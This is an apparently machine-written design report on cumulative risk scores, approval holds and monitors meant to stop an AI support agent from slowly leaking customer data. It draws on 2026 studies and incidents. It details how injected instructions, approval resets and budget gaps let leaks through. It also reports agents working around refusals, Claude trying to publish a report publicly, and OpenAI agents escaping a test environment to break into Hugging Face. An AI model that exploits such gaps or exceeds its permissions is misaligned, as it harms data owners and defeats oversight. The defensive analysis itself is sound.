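*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Surapani and colleagues list the kinds of action that usually can't be undone and would do serious damage if wrong: external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments. For a guardrail against leaks, external messages and permission changes matter most. If an agent changes a folder's settings so that anyone with the link can open it, the data is exposed even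 though the agent has sent nothing.

Agents also find ways to send data that the designer didn't think of. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A list of guarded actions that included only "email" and "web request" would have missed this. It is safer to start from the full list of tools and guard each one that can reach outside the company.

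Reads and searches should add points but run without approval. A customer record that the agent has read is still inside the company, and the check can still stop the agent from sending it out. Suppose instead that the check could hold any call, and the support agent began a second ticket in the same session with a total of 19. Its second help-page search would bring the total to 21, and a reviewer would have to approve the search. Reviewers would always approve such a routine request, so asking them would only get them into the habit of clicking "approve".

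### How a hold works

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, sets out the sequence:

1. The model proposes a call that needs approval. The software records an interruption instead of running the call.
2. The software returns the pending calls and the state of the run, which contains what the agent needs to continue. If the review may take a while, the company can store this state.
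3. The company's application approves or rejects each pending call.
4. The same run resumes from the saved state.

For a cumulative score, the saved state has to include the total and the high-water mark, or every pause resets them. In OpenAI's example, a tool that cancels orders always needs approval, whereas the support company's check would use the total to determine whether each call needs it.

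*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) limits each approval to the exact call that the reviewer saw, as Agent libOS does. The software should also check the per-action rules again when the run resumes, because someone may have closed the ticket in the meantime.

The company also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. If actions ran after a timeout, an attacker could get one through by acting at night, when reviewers may be away. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out. In unattended runs, Anthropic's Claude Code denies calls that need approval unless a rule or script has already approved them.

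After a refusal, the agent may try to reach the same goal another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests and watching the agent continue with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. If a reviewer refuses the support agent's web request, the check should therefore hold every later external send on that ticket, whatever the total risk score.

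### Who or what should decide

A person's approval is only one possible response to a crossed threshold.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log the call and let it run | While the company is still setting the threshold | The data has left before anyone reads the log |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | Loops and honest mistakes | A redirected agent can insist |
| Ask a stronger automatic check | Frequent holds | It misses some attacks |
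| Ask the user | Personal assistants | The user may approve out of habit |
| Ask a security officer | Signs of an attack | Slow, and the officer may not know the work |
| Block the call | Actions that nobody should approve | Legitimate work fails |

Administrators of the coding tool Cursor can choose to allow an action, warn about it, require an extra approval step or deny it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

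A support employee, rather than the user, should approve or reject the support agent's held actions, because the user is whoever wrote the ticket and may be the attacker. Suspicious actions, such as repeated requests to one unknown server, should go to a security officer.

#### Asking the agent to reconsider

Du and colleagues' RATION blocks any call that breaks a limit in the user's request. If a call would cross one of the limits learned from past runs, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and multiplies that limit by 1.5 so that the same level of activity doesn't cause another interruption. The agent's next proposal then goes through the same check. This takes one extra model step and works at any hour, although Du and colleagues suggest that products could ask the user instead when one is present.

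Asking the model to reconsider is a less independent check than asking a human, because the model still has the injected instruction in its history. An agent stuck in a loop may well stop, but an agent redirected by an injection may propose the same call again.

The threshold also grows quickly. With RATION's rule, the support agent's threshold would rise from 20 to 30, then 45, then 67.5. Stealing 200 customers' records one at a time adds 2,200 points, and the agent would have to insist only 12 times to raise the threshold that far. A person asked the same question 12 times would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

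#### Asking a stronger automatic check

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier, a model that decides whether to block a tool call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach the classifier directly.

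On 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent.

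When the software blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks a person. This is a small cumulative score, with one point for each block.

The support company could have a similar classifier review actions before its employees do. It should give the classifier the tool calls, the data labels and the company's own description of the agent's job, but should not give it the tickets as the "user's messages", since they come from strangers.

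Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic gate that tracks which files the agent built from which data. The gate reduced the number of attacked runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for another. With the gate, each model completed four fewer of 120 legitimate runs. The gate also blocked calls when its records were too incomplete to judge them, and in a test with missing records, the completion rate for legitimate runs fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with a note of what is missing, and letting the gate handle the rest.

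### What an approval does to the total

With a plain sum and a threshold of 20, the support agent that handles several tickets in one session has a total of 30 just before its second reply. The reply would raise the total to 38. The check holds the reply, and an employee approves it. The third ticket will add 19 points. The last column of the table shows how many customers' records an injected instruction could send out right after the approval without triggering another hold.

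| Effect of the approval | Total and threshold afterwards | Third reply | Records a leak could send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the total to zero | 0 of 20 | 19: runs | 4 |
| Subtract the approved email | 30 of 20 | 49: hold | 0 |
| Raise the threshold by half until the reply fits | 38 of 45 | 57: hold | 2 |
| Leave both unchanged | 38 of 20 | 57: hold | 0 |

A full reset is convenient because the third reply runs without a hold, but it also gives the agent a new allowance of points that it could use to leak data. The agent can read two more records and send them in one web request for 16 points. That request can also include the first two customers' records, which are still in the agent's history.

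The loss can be far larger than four records. An injected instruction could make the agent read 200 records during the second ticket. The check then holds the ordinary reply to the customer. The reply seems harmless if the employee looks at nothing else, and approving it resets the total to zero. The agent can then send all 200 records in one web request, which adds 6 points to the total.

Raising the threshold can give the agent as much room as a reset. If the company adds a new allowance of 20 to the approved total of 38, the threshold becomes 58, so the third reply, which brings the total to 57, runs without approval. Multiplying by 1.5 instead gives the agent less room at first, but more with each approval.

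The check will hold every later reply whether or not the approved call's score is subtracted from the total. Most of the total comes from the first ticket and the reads, which keep it above the threshold. Subtracting the score seems fair, since a person has accepted that risk, but leaving the total alone gives a more accurate record of what the agent has done.

The best rule is that an approval lets one call run and changes nothing else. The third ticket should get a new allowance because the software has started a new total and cleared the history, not because somebody approved an email.

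If a long ticket needs several more replies after the total has passed the threshold, the employee could permit further emails to that customer until the ticket closes. Those emails would still add points, and the rules on recipients and on other customers' data would still apply. The check would also hold anything else the agent tried to send. The permission has to expire with the ticket because asking for approval too often encourages people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, as Surapani and colleagues warn.

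### What the approver has to see

A routine ticket with eight searches reaches a score of 21 at the reply, and the slow leak reaches 22 at its second web request. An employee who sees only "21 of 20" or "22 of 20" cannot tell which action to refuse, but the rest of the approval request makes it obvious.

| | Routine ticket | Slow leak |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 21 | 22 |
| Proposed call | Email an answer | Web request with a customer record |
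| Recipient | The customer who wrote the ticket | An unknown outside server |
| Data labels | Confidential, one customer | Confidential, two customers |
| Earlier calls | Eight help-page searches, one record read | First record read and sent to the same server, second record read |

The proposed call can look harmless when viewed without the earlier ones. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only the earlier calls show that the file contains what the user said not to send.

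A study tested how much the history helps by having 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group used a different screen.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
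| Same facts, with relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Linking the relevant steps may have helped further, but with so few participants the adjusted difference could be from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. The linked screen also didn't help with violations that depended on several intermediate steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either version. That is a concern for slow exfiltration, which takes many steps. A request for approval should therefore give counts of repeated steps ("14 customers read, 13 requests to this server") instead of listing 27 calls.

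The software should take all of this from its own log and leave out the agent's explanation, since an injected instruction can also supply a convincing reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether anyone can undo the action, and how. The approver also needs more choices than yes and no. Surapani and colleagues would let the person approve once, narrow the permission, edit the arguments or refuse. For example, removing a second customer's details from an email is often better than refusing to send it.

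### How often people catch bad requests

People approve almost everything that agents ask for. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in a later report it put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these figures don't prove that people are careless.

A better test is to plant a bad request. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue lowered the refusal rate, but most testers missed the command even when they were fresh.

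The auto mode classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it had allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approvals with its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People guarding their own customers' data might do better, though the gap between the testers and the classifier is large.

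*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. When a model handled some of the safe actions and left the other actions to people, they approved 46.1% of the seven.

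A third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule always allowed the action, never allowed it, or required the assistant to ask. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, so asking didn't stop most of those actions. They didn't see actions they had already allowed or forbidden, so their approval rate isn't fully comparable with the other groups' rates. Some of the seven actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

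The results of the three studies differ widely, perhaps partly because the share of unsafe requests differed. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, and people approved 24% to 55% of the unsafe ones. In Yan's study, seven in 18 were unsafe, and people approved 40% to 67% of those. In Anthropic's study, each session had one unsafe request, and people approved it 86% of the time. The studies differ in many other ways, but the support company should plan for the 86% figure, because almost all of its holds will be false alarms.

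Too many requests can also lead people to turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code the script contains. The employees who review the support agent's held actions should not be able to switch the check off.

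Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people think harder about an occasional decision that covers several steps. A hold triggered by a cumulative score can present that kind of decision if holds are rare and the request describes the whole sequence.

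### Prohibitions outside the score

Surapani and colleagues argue that a risk score must not replace fixed prohibitions. One reason is that a harmful action can score too low to be stopped, as the leaked password did with only 6 of 20. Another is that a high score only sends the action to a person for approval, and the studies of approvals show that people often say yes. A prohibition applies whatever the total score is and doesn't depend on an attentive reviewer.

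In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then send the email. The software denies both calls because the task gave the agent permission only to read the calendar. It uses no risk score and doesn't have to detect that the invitation is an attack. The user can review the denial afterwards.

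*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a three-stage approval process: rules that always deny, rules that always allow, and a person's decision on everything else. A cumulative score fits between the second and third stages and determines which of the remaining guarded actions need a person's approval. Calls that match an allow rule should skip the hold but still add their points to the score.

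Allow rules, which approve actions in advance, have to be narrow. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for some shell commands. Many of these rules permitted any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same as permitting every command. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules.

Anthropic's auto mode is also designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The support company could treat passwords and bulk exports of customer data the same way. It would then use the score only for calls it would accept in isolation, such as a reply to the right customer after the agent has read an unusual number of other people's records.

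## Does a running total catch slow leaks that per-action rules miss?

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the support agent read forty customers' records one at a time and send each to an outside server before reading the next. A per-action rule that allows at most 50 records per call misses all forty, because no call involves more than one. A running total with a threshold of 20 would reach 22 at the second send, so the check would hold that request after one record had leaked.

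*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes the same gap, where an agent can list a whole set of records through small queries that are each permitted. It suggests tracking how the agent's behaviour changes over a session, including how many data sources it touches and how often it reads sensitive data. Du and colleagues put both kinds of rule into one policy, with a limit of $200 on each transfer and a limit of three emails over the whole task.

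### Forty records under four rules

A running total should also be compared with label-flow rules, which restrict where data may go based on the labels on what the agent has read. The simplest rule requires approval for every external send after a confidential read. It stops the leak before the first record gets out, but it also holds every normal reply for review. At 2,000 tickets a day and two minutes per review, that takes about 67 hours of review a day. The running total doesn't hold replies on a single ticket that needs seven or fewer searches.

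In this example, the rule on permitted readers that Costa and colleagues use works better than the total, because it allows the reply to the customer and blocks the request to the unknown server. But it doesn't prevent leaks through a recipient who is on the list. For example, the agent might be allowed to send customers' details to a courier's website to arrange deliveries, and an attacker could have access to an account there.

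| Rule | Records lost to an unknown server | Records lost through the courier's site | Ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 records per call | 40 | 40 | Runs |
| Approval for every external send after a confidential read | 0 | 0 | Held |
| Send only to permitted readers | 0 | 40 | Runs |
| Running total, threshold 20 | 1 | 1 | Runs |

The table assumes that reviewers refuse every held request that is part of the leak. A company that can list the permitted readers should do that first, then use the running total to limit how much goes to them.

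Exceptions to label-flow rules also need a running total. If a policy releases yes-or-no answers about confidential data, 14 answers are enough to work out a four-digit PIN, and a rule applied to each answer separately would release all 14. Costa and colleagues note that a designer could extend their software to check the whole sequence of actions. Such a check could limit the number of answers released.

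A running total can't distinguish a leak from ordinary work that scores the same points. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in forty separate tickets. On each one, the agent runs six searches, reads one record and emails it to the attacker, for a total of 19 points. An ordinary ticket scores the same 19 points in the same order. A plain sum, a window, a decaying sum and CUSUM all use only those points, so each gives the leak and the ordinary ticket the same total. Any threshold therefore either holds both for approval or allows both.

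A longer-lived total for the customer database would do little better. The leak adds forty reads to a day that already has about 2,000, a rise of 2%. To tell the leak from normal work, the check needs information that these points leave out, such as whether the email goes to the customer who wrote the ticket.

Three experiments from 2026 compare a check with memory to one that judges each step alone. The experiments differ in whether repeated requests, injected instructions or leaked content build up over time.

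### Five hundred identical transfers

Fernandez tested repetition by having one simulated agent ask the Agent Control Protocol for the same kind of money transfer 500 times. Each request scored 35 for the transfer and 0 for the public account, within the limit of 39 for running without approval. A second copy of the software used the same formula and limits but had no record of past requests.

The copy without memory approved all 500 requests. The full version approved two.

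| Requests | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 35 | Ran |
| 3–10 | 35 + 15 = 50 | Sent to a person |
| 11–13 | 35 + 15 + 20 = 70 | Refused |
| 14–500 | Not scored | Blocked by a lockout |

The third request triggers the five-minute rule on repetition. The eleventh also triggers the one-minute rule, which brings the score to the refusal limit. The third refusal starts a lockout that normally lasts five minutes, but Fernandez gave all 500 requests the same timestamp, so the lockout never ended.

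Changing the limit would not have helped the version without memory, because a limit of 35 or more allows all 500 requests and a lower one stops even the first.

Anyone copying the formula may get different results depending on the cap on repetition points and when the software records a request. The refusals in this test depend on the full 35 points for repetition. With the summary's cap of 30, the score would stop at 65, and the software would send 498 requests to a person and refuse none. The software in this test also recorded each request before scoring it, so the third request counted itself. Under the protocol's later rule, the software would record a request only after deciding on it, which would let a third transfer run.

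#### What the test leaves out

The result shows that a check needs memory to stop repetition, but it is weak evidence about slow leaks because all 500 requests arrived at once. An agent that makes one request every three minutes never makes three within five minutes, so under the published rules each request scores 35 and all 500 run in about 25 hours, unless other software flags the frequency as unusual. A plain sum of the scores would keep rising however slowly the requests arrived, and with a threshold of 100 the check would hold the third request, at 105 points.

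Fernandez designed both the system and the workload, which contains no legitimate work that the system could have stopped by mistake. A payroll agent that pays 500 employees from one account would make much the same requests, and its third payment would have to wait for approval. The figure of two approved requests also leaves out reviewers' decisions. If reviewers approved all eight requests sent to them, ten transfers would run.

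#### Adding memory to an existing rule engine

Fernandez also compared the protocol with Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against written rules. In this test, which used ten requests and lower limits on repetition, Open Policy Agent allowed all ten. The protocol approved two, sent one to a person, refused three and blocked the last four in a lockout.

However, when Fernandez supplied a count of earlier requests with each new one, Open Policy Agent refused requests once the count reached its limit. A company can therefore add memory to its existing rules. Other software must keep the count and, as with any shared total, ensure that the decision and the update happen in one uninterrupted step.

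When each transfer already scored too high on its own, memory didn't change which ones ran. In a series of six 80-point transfers from a restricted account, the versions with and without memory both stopped all six.

#### False denials

Fernandez reports a false-denial rate of zero (no refusals of legitimate requests), but the evidence is thin. One test put 20 scripted requests through five sets of limits, and none of the five refused a request that was allowed to run at the standard setting. Only six were, so the rate is based on six requests. Fernandez also doesn't count false holds. The two strictest settings each sent one more request to a person, which would matter in a guardrail that depends on reviewers' time.

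That test was a baseline without history, so it could not reveal mistakes that memory causes. The other evidence comes from the simulated attack. Weather lookups and profile reads still ran afterward, but the audit function did not. Fernandez does not count those refusals as false, because the audit function needed approval even before the attack.

Both results must be weighed against the false denial that harmless reads caused under the second version of the scoring. A check without memory would not have made that error, so a company that adds memory should look for similar errors in its own agent's work.

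Pan and colleagues compared their method, which assesses risk across several steps, with Progent, which checks tool calls against permission rules. On the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o, their method missed 3.9% of risky cases and Progent missed 46.5%. The two methods also judge individual calls differently, so assessing risk across steps may explain only part of the gap. Both wrongly flagged about 37% of harmless cases, which would mean roughly 740 tickets a day at the support company.

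### Why a total can amplify a weak signal but not create one

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, studied injected instructions rather than repeated actions. An attacker can spread instructions over many messages and tool results so that each piece looks mild. Corll used a fixed detector that scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.50, and asked whether adding up the scores over a whole run would reveal attacks in which no single piece triggers the alarm.

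Corll summarised each run with two numbers, its highest single score and the highest value its CUSUM total reached. CUSUM subtracts an amount, k, at each step. Here k was the median score of harmless text, so only text that scored above that median could raise the total.

The study reports its results as AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

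#### A gain on attacks that were not slow

The first test compared nine attacks with 40 harmless runs. Judging each piece of text separately gave an AUC of 0.766, while the CUSUM total for the whole run gave 0.858. The gain of 0.092 has a 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.155, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But these attacks were concentrated, with at least one piece of text that already scored high. Taking the highest score in each run gave an AUC of 0.828. The CUSUM total was only 0.031 better, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.100, so the test does not show that adding up scores works better than taking the maximum. The gain was larger, at 0.137, with an earlier, weaker detector, because that detector left more room for a whole-run summary to improve the result.

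#### Mild instructions in a longer run

The next two tests were closer to slow attacks. In the first, attacked runs contained four instructions to send a code repository to an outsider, each scoring below the alarm level. In the second, the instructions covered a wider range of actions, such as file downloads, and included a shopping scenario. Corll compared both with runs that contained harmless insertions.

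The measure was how much higher a run's CUSUM total was with the inserted text than without it. Subtracting the score without the text was necessary because the runs chosen for repository attacks tended to score higher than the harmless ones even before anything was inserted.

| | Repository exfiltration | Broader actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs in the final comparison | 4 | 3 |
| Median rise from attack text | 0.042 | 0 |
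| Median rise from harmless text | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| AUC | 0.708 | 0.167 |

For repository exfiltration, four attacked runs and six harmless ones make 24 possible pairs. The attack text caused the larger rise in 17 of them, an AUC of 0.708. Comparing the rise in each run's highest single score gave an AUC of only 0.417, which suggests that the effect came from several mildly raised scores. Two of the harmless runs still rose more than two of the attacked ones.

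For the broader actions, an AUC of 0.167 means harmless text usually raised the total more than attack text did. The attack text added nothing to the total in any of the three runs.

The difference comes from the detector. In both tests, k was about 0.43. A piece of text that scores 0.48 adds 0.05 to the total, so four such pieces add 0.20 if nothing in between lowers the total. A piece that scores 0.41 adds nothing, even if similar pieces keep appearing. In the broader test, the detector scored almost every action at about 0.42, whether or not it belonged to an attack.

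The same limit applies to any sum. Suppose steps in an attack score δ higher than ordinary steps on average, and individual scores vary with a standard deviation of σ. After n independent steps, the attack's total is on average nδ higher than normal, while the standard deviation of the total is only σ√n. The attack therefore stands out by δ√n / σ standard deviations. If δ is 0.02 and σ is 0.05, one step stands out by 0.4 standard deviations, which is easy to miss, and 25 steps stand out by 2. If δ is zero, as with the forty tickets that each scored 19, the attack doesn't stand out however many steps it takes.

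Corll tried values of k from 0.25 to 0.50 in the broader test and found none at which the attack text added more than the harmless text did. At 0.25, the totals for whole runs appeared to separate attacks from harmless work, with an AUC of 0.889. However, the attacked runs were longer and had higher scores to begin with, so such a check would mostly have flagged long GitHub tasks.

This means the support company would benefit more from scoring each action better, such as by giving extra points to an email sent to the wrong address, than from a cleverer way of adding up the points.

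#### Why reruns are not independent evidence

The four attacked runs in the repository test came from only three tasks. Running four models on each task would produce 12 results, but runs of the same task share the same steps and have similar starting scores and instructions, so a quirk of that task can affect all four. The 12 results would therefore provide little evidence of how much results vary between tasks.

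Corll calls such repeats pseudo-replicates and counts tasks instead of runs. Even perfect results from three tasks would be modest evidence, because by chance alone the three attacks would rank above all six harmless results in one of 84 possible arrangements, or 1.2% of the time. The observed results were far from perfect, so the repository test demonstrates how a total can help but does not measure how often it would. Corll describes the test this way and does not offer the method as a finished detector.

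### Adding up leaked information in bits

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested their monitor, NIMBUS, which is meant to catch an agent that leaks a password or access key a little at a time. A filter that looks for whole keys won't recognise a key leaked one character per reply.

NIMBUS estimates how many bits of information each reply reveals about the agent's secrets. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the possibilities, and a random letter or digit carries about six. The estimate works in four steps:

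1. A trained model called the critic compares the reply, in the context of the conversation so far, with the real set of secrets and 16 false ones.
2. It scores how well each of the 17 sets matches the reply. The software converts these scores into shares that add up to 1, and q is the share of the real set.
3. The estimated leak is log₂(17 × q) bits. If the critic cannot tell the real set from the false ones, q is 1/17 and the estimate is zero. If q is one half, the estimate is about 3.1 bits. If the critic is certain, it is 4.09 bits, the highest possible value for one reply.
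4. The software adds the estimate to the conversation's total. Once the total reaches 90% of the budget, it removes the suspicious parts of the reply, and at 100% it blocks the reply.

In principle, a running total avoids the label explosion that comes with the high-water mark, because a message containing only a help link should add almost nothing to the total.

#### Results on slow credential leaks

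Chauhan and Revankar built 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight turns contained an attempt to leak a small amount of a credential. They gave NIMBUS a budget of 10 bits and compared it with three checks that judge each turn separately: a search for the exact text of the credentials, a search for decoy credentials planted in the agent's context, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

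| Check | Conversations detected | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 0% | 0% |
| Planted decoys | 6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard on each turn | 12% | 4% |
| NIMBUS | 90% | 0% |

This large gap is the most direct evidence from the three experiments that a running total can catch slow leaks that single checks miss. NIMBUS detected the leaks at about turn 9. If the attempts were spread evenly, two or three would have happened by then, so part of a credential can already be exposed when the leak is detected.

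Chauhan and Revankar wrote the small suite themselves and describe the results as preliminary. Detecting 45 of 50 conversations is compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 79% to 96%, and the range is wider if many of the conversations are similar.

#### Why the budget is not a guarantee

More than 10 bits can leak under a 10-bit NIMBUS budget, because the estimation method gives only a lower bound on the information in each reply. A guaranteed limit would need an upper bound, so Chauhan and Revankar call the running total a practical signal.

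The maximum of 4.09 bits per reply also means that two replies can add at most 8.2 bits, which is below the 9 bits at which NIMBUS starts to remove text. So with a budget of 10, it lets the first two replies through unchanged even if each contains a whole password. Chauhan and Revankar rely on the other parts of their system to catch large leaks. The conversations that NIMBUS missed tended to leak early and end before the total got high enough. An attacker can also start a new conversation to get a new budget, unless the company stores the total across sessions.

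The most serious gap for agents is that NIMBUS checks only the text of replies, not the arguments of tool calls. The support agent leaks records through web requests and emails, which are both tool calls, so NIMBUS as tested would miss the leak. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the same accounting to the arguments before each call runs, but they did not test this. Arguments may be harder to score because legitimate calls often have to contain credentials.

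### Has a slow leak by an agent happened in public?

A news search found no public incident in which an attacker used an AI agent to move data out through many small, permitted steps. This is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare, since a successful one may go unnoticed.

The closest case is in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*. An engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a settings file that also contained production passwords and other credentials. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an external AI service. The account comes from the security company NordLayer, whose monitoring product uncovered the incident.

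This leak was repeated over several weeks, but it was accidental, and the first session had already exposed the whole file. A total that resets with each session would not have linked the 10 reads. A hold on external sends might not have helped either, because an agent that uses an externally hosted model sends data out whenever it reads that data into the conversation. A rule that blocks the agent from reading credential files is better protection.

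OpenAI agents moved much faster when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a set of 544 objects, including stolen files, that the agents uploaded to two public repositories in less than nine hours, a rate of more than one a minute. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI took about another week to realise that its own technology was responsible.

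A running total would have exceeded any reasonable threshold early in such an attack, but only if the calls had gone through the check. The attackers had escaped their test environment and were working from an outside system, so a score kept inside the test environment would have missed most of what they did.

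## Testing the whole guardrail before it goes live

A cumulative score is only one part of a guardrail. Per-action rules stop some attacks before the score is high enough to require approval, and a reviewer can approve a call that the guardrail has held. A test therefore has to run all the parts together, on ordinary work and on attacks, and then remove parts to find out which ones help.

### What to measure

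The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that does nothing has a rate of zero, so the test should also measure task success, the share of tasks the agent completes. Du and colleagues measure task success with and without an attack. Under attack, the two rates can add up to more than 100%, because an agent can answer the customer and leak the record in the same run.

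False holds and approvals per session measure the burden on the company. They differ because one long ticket may need five approvals but is only one interrupted ticket.

The last measure is the loss before the first hold. For the support agent, this is the number of records that get out before the check intervenes, which is one in the leak of forty records. The attack success rate for that session is 100% if the attacker wanted one record and 0% if the attacker wanted all forty. If the attacker wanted all forty, a guardrail that stopped the leak after 39 records would also score 0%.

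Du and colleagues, *FinHarness*, and Pan and colleagues do not report this loss. Their benchmarks record a yes or no for each attack, so the results can be averaged over tasks as different as sending a payment and deleting a file, even though lost records, money and files have no common unit.

Automated tests also have no reviewer, so the tester has to decide what happens after a hold. *FinHarness* tested LlamaFirewall, a ready-made guardrail that held 158 of 311 steps in attacked cases for a human decision and blocked none outright. When the test passed those holds to the agent as advice, attacks succeeded in 40.2% of cases and the agent approved 50.5% of legitimate ones. Counting the holds as blocks in the same recorded runs lowered attack success to 5.6% and legitimate approvals to 26.2%.

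A company should therefore calculate its results twice, once with a reviewer who approves everything and once with a reviewer who refuses everything. It can also estimate the loss before the first refusal. Suppose reviewers approve 86% of the held requests in the leak, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, and each decision is independent. On average, about six more records then get out before someone refuses, so the leak totals about seven records instead of one.

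### RATION on four benchmarks

RATION, Du and colleagues' system for limiting calls and tokens, has the broadest published test of the three. They compared it with 13 other defences, including reminders in the prompt, detectors for injected text, and filters that remove tools from the agent. The agent used GPT-5.4 on DTap, which covers 14 kinds of work, and GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks.

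| Benchmark | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Each cell gives the result without a defence and then with RATION. No other defence had both a lower attack success rate and a higher completion rate under attack than RATION on any of the four benchmarks. Some let fewer attacks succeed. A filter that fixes the list of tools before the agent starts cut attack success on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 29.0% of tasks without an attack. On AgentDyn, the same filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks.

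The choice of models makes the near-zero rates less impressive. Without any defence, 0.0% of the attacks on AgentDyn and 0.2% on AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4, which left almost nothing for a defence to prevent. Du and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 on those two benchmarks so that they could compare defences. DTap is the harder test, and about one attack in six still succeeded on it.

DTap's customer-service tasks are the closest to the support agent's work. RATION reduced attack success on these tasks from 40.6% to 4.0% with GPT-5.4. With four other models, the rate under RATION ranged from 6.9% for Kimi K3 to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company should repeat its tests when it changes models. The completion rate under attack doesn't help compare defences here, because it was 100% for all of them, even the tool filter, with which the agent completed only 41.9% of the tasks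 when there was no attack.

RATION also reduced harm that no attacker had caused. In one test, a web address the user had named returned a "not found" error, and the agent sometimes responded by probing addresses nobody had asked for. The agent behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs without a defence, 25.0% with the best alternative and none with RATION. The percentages are multiples of about eight points, which suggests only a dozen runs, but a company can easily include errors like this in its own test.

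The agent used about a third more tokens on DTap's telecom tasks with the extra protection than with no defence. Ordinary software does most of the checking, and only the setup for each task needs a language model.

### Which of RATION's rules did the work

Du and colleagues switched the rules on one group at a time to separate their effects. The first group limits single calls according to the user's request, for example by fixing the recipient of an email. The second adds limits on totals, also based on the request, such as at most three emails. The third permits only tools that the agent used in similar past tasks, and the fourth adds the behavioural limits that RATION learns from those tasks.

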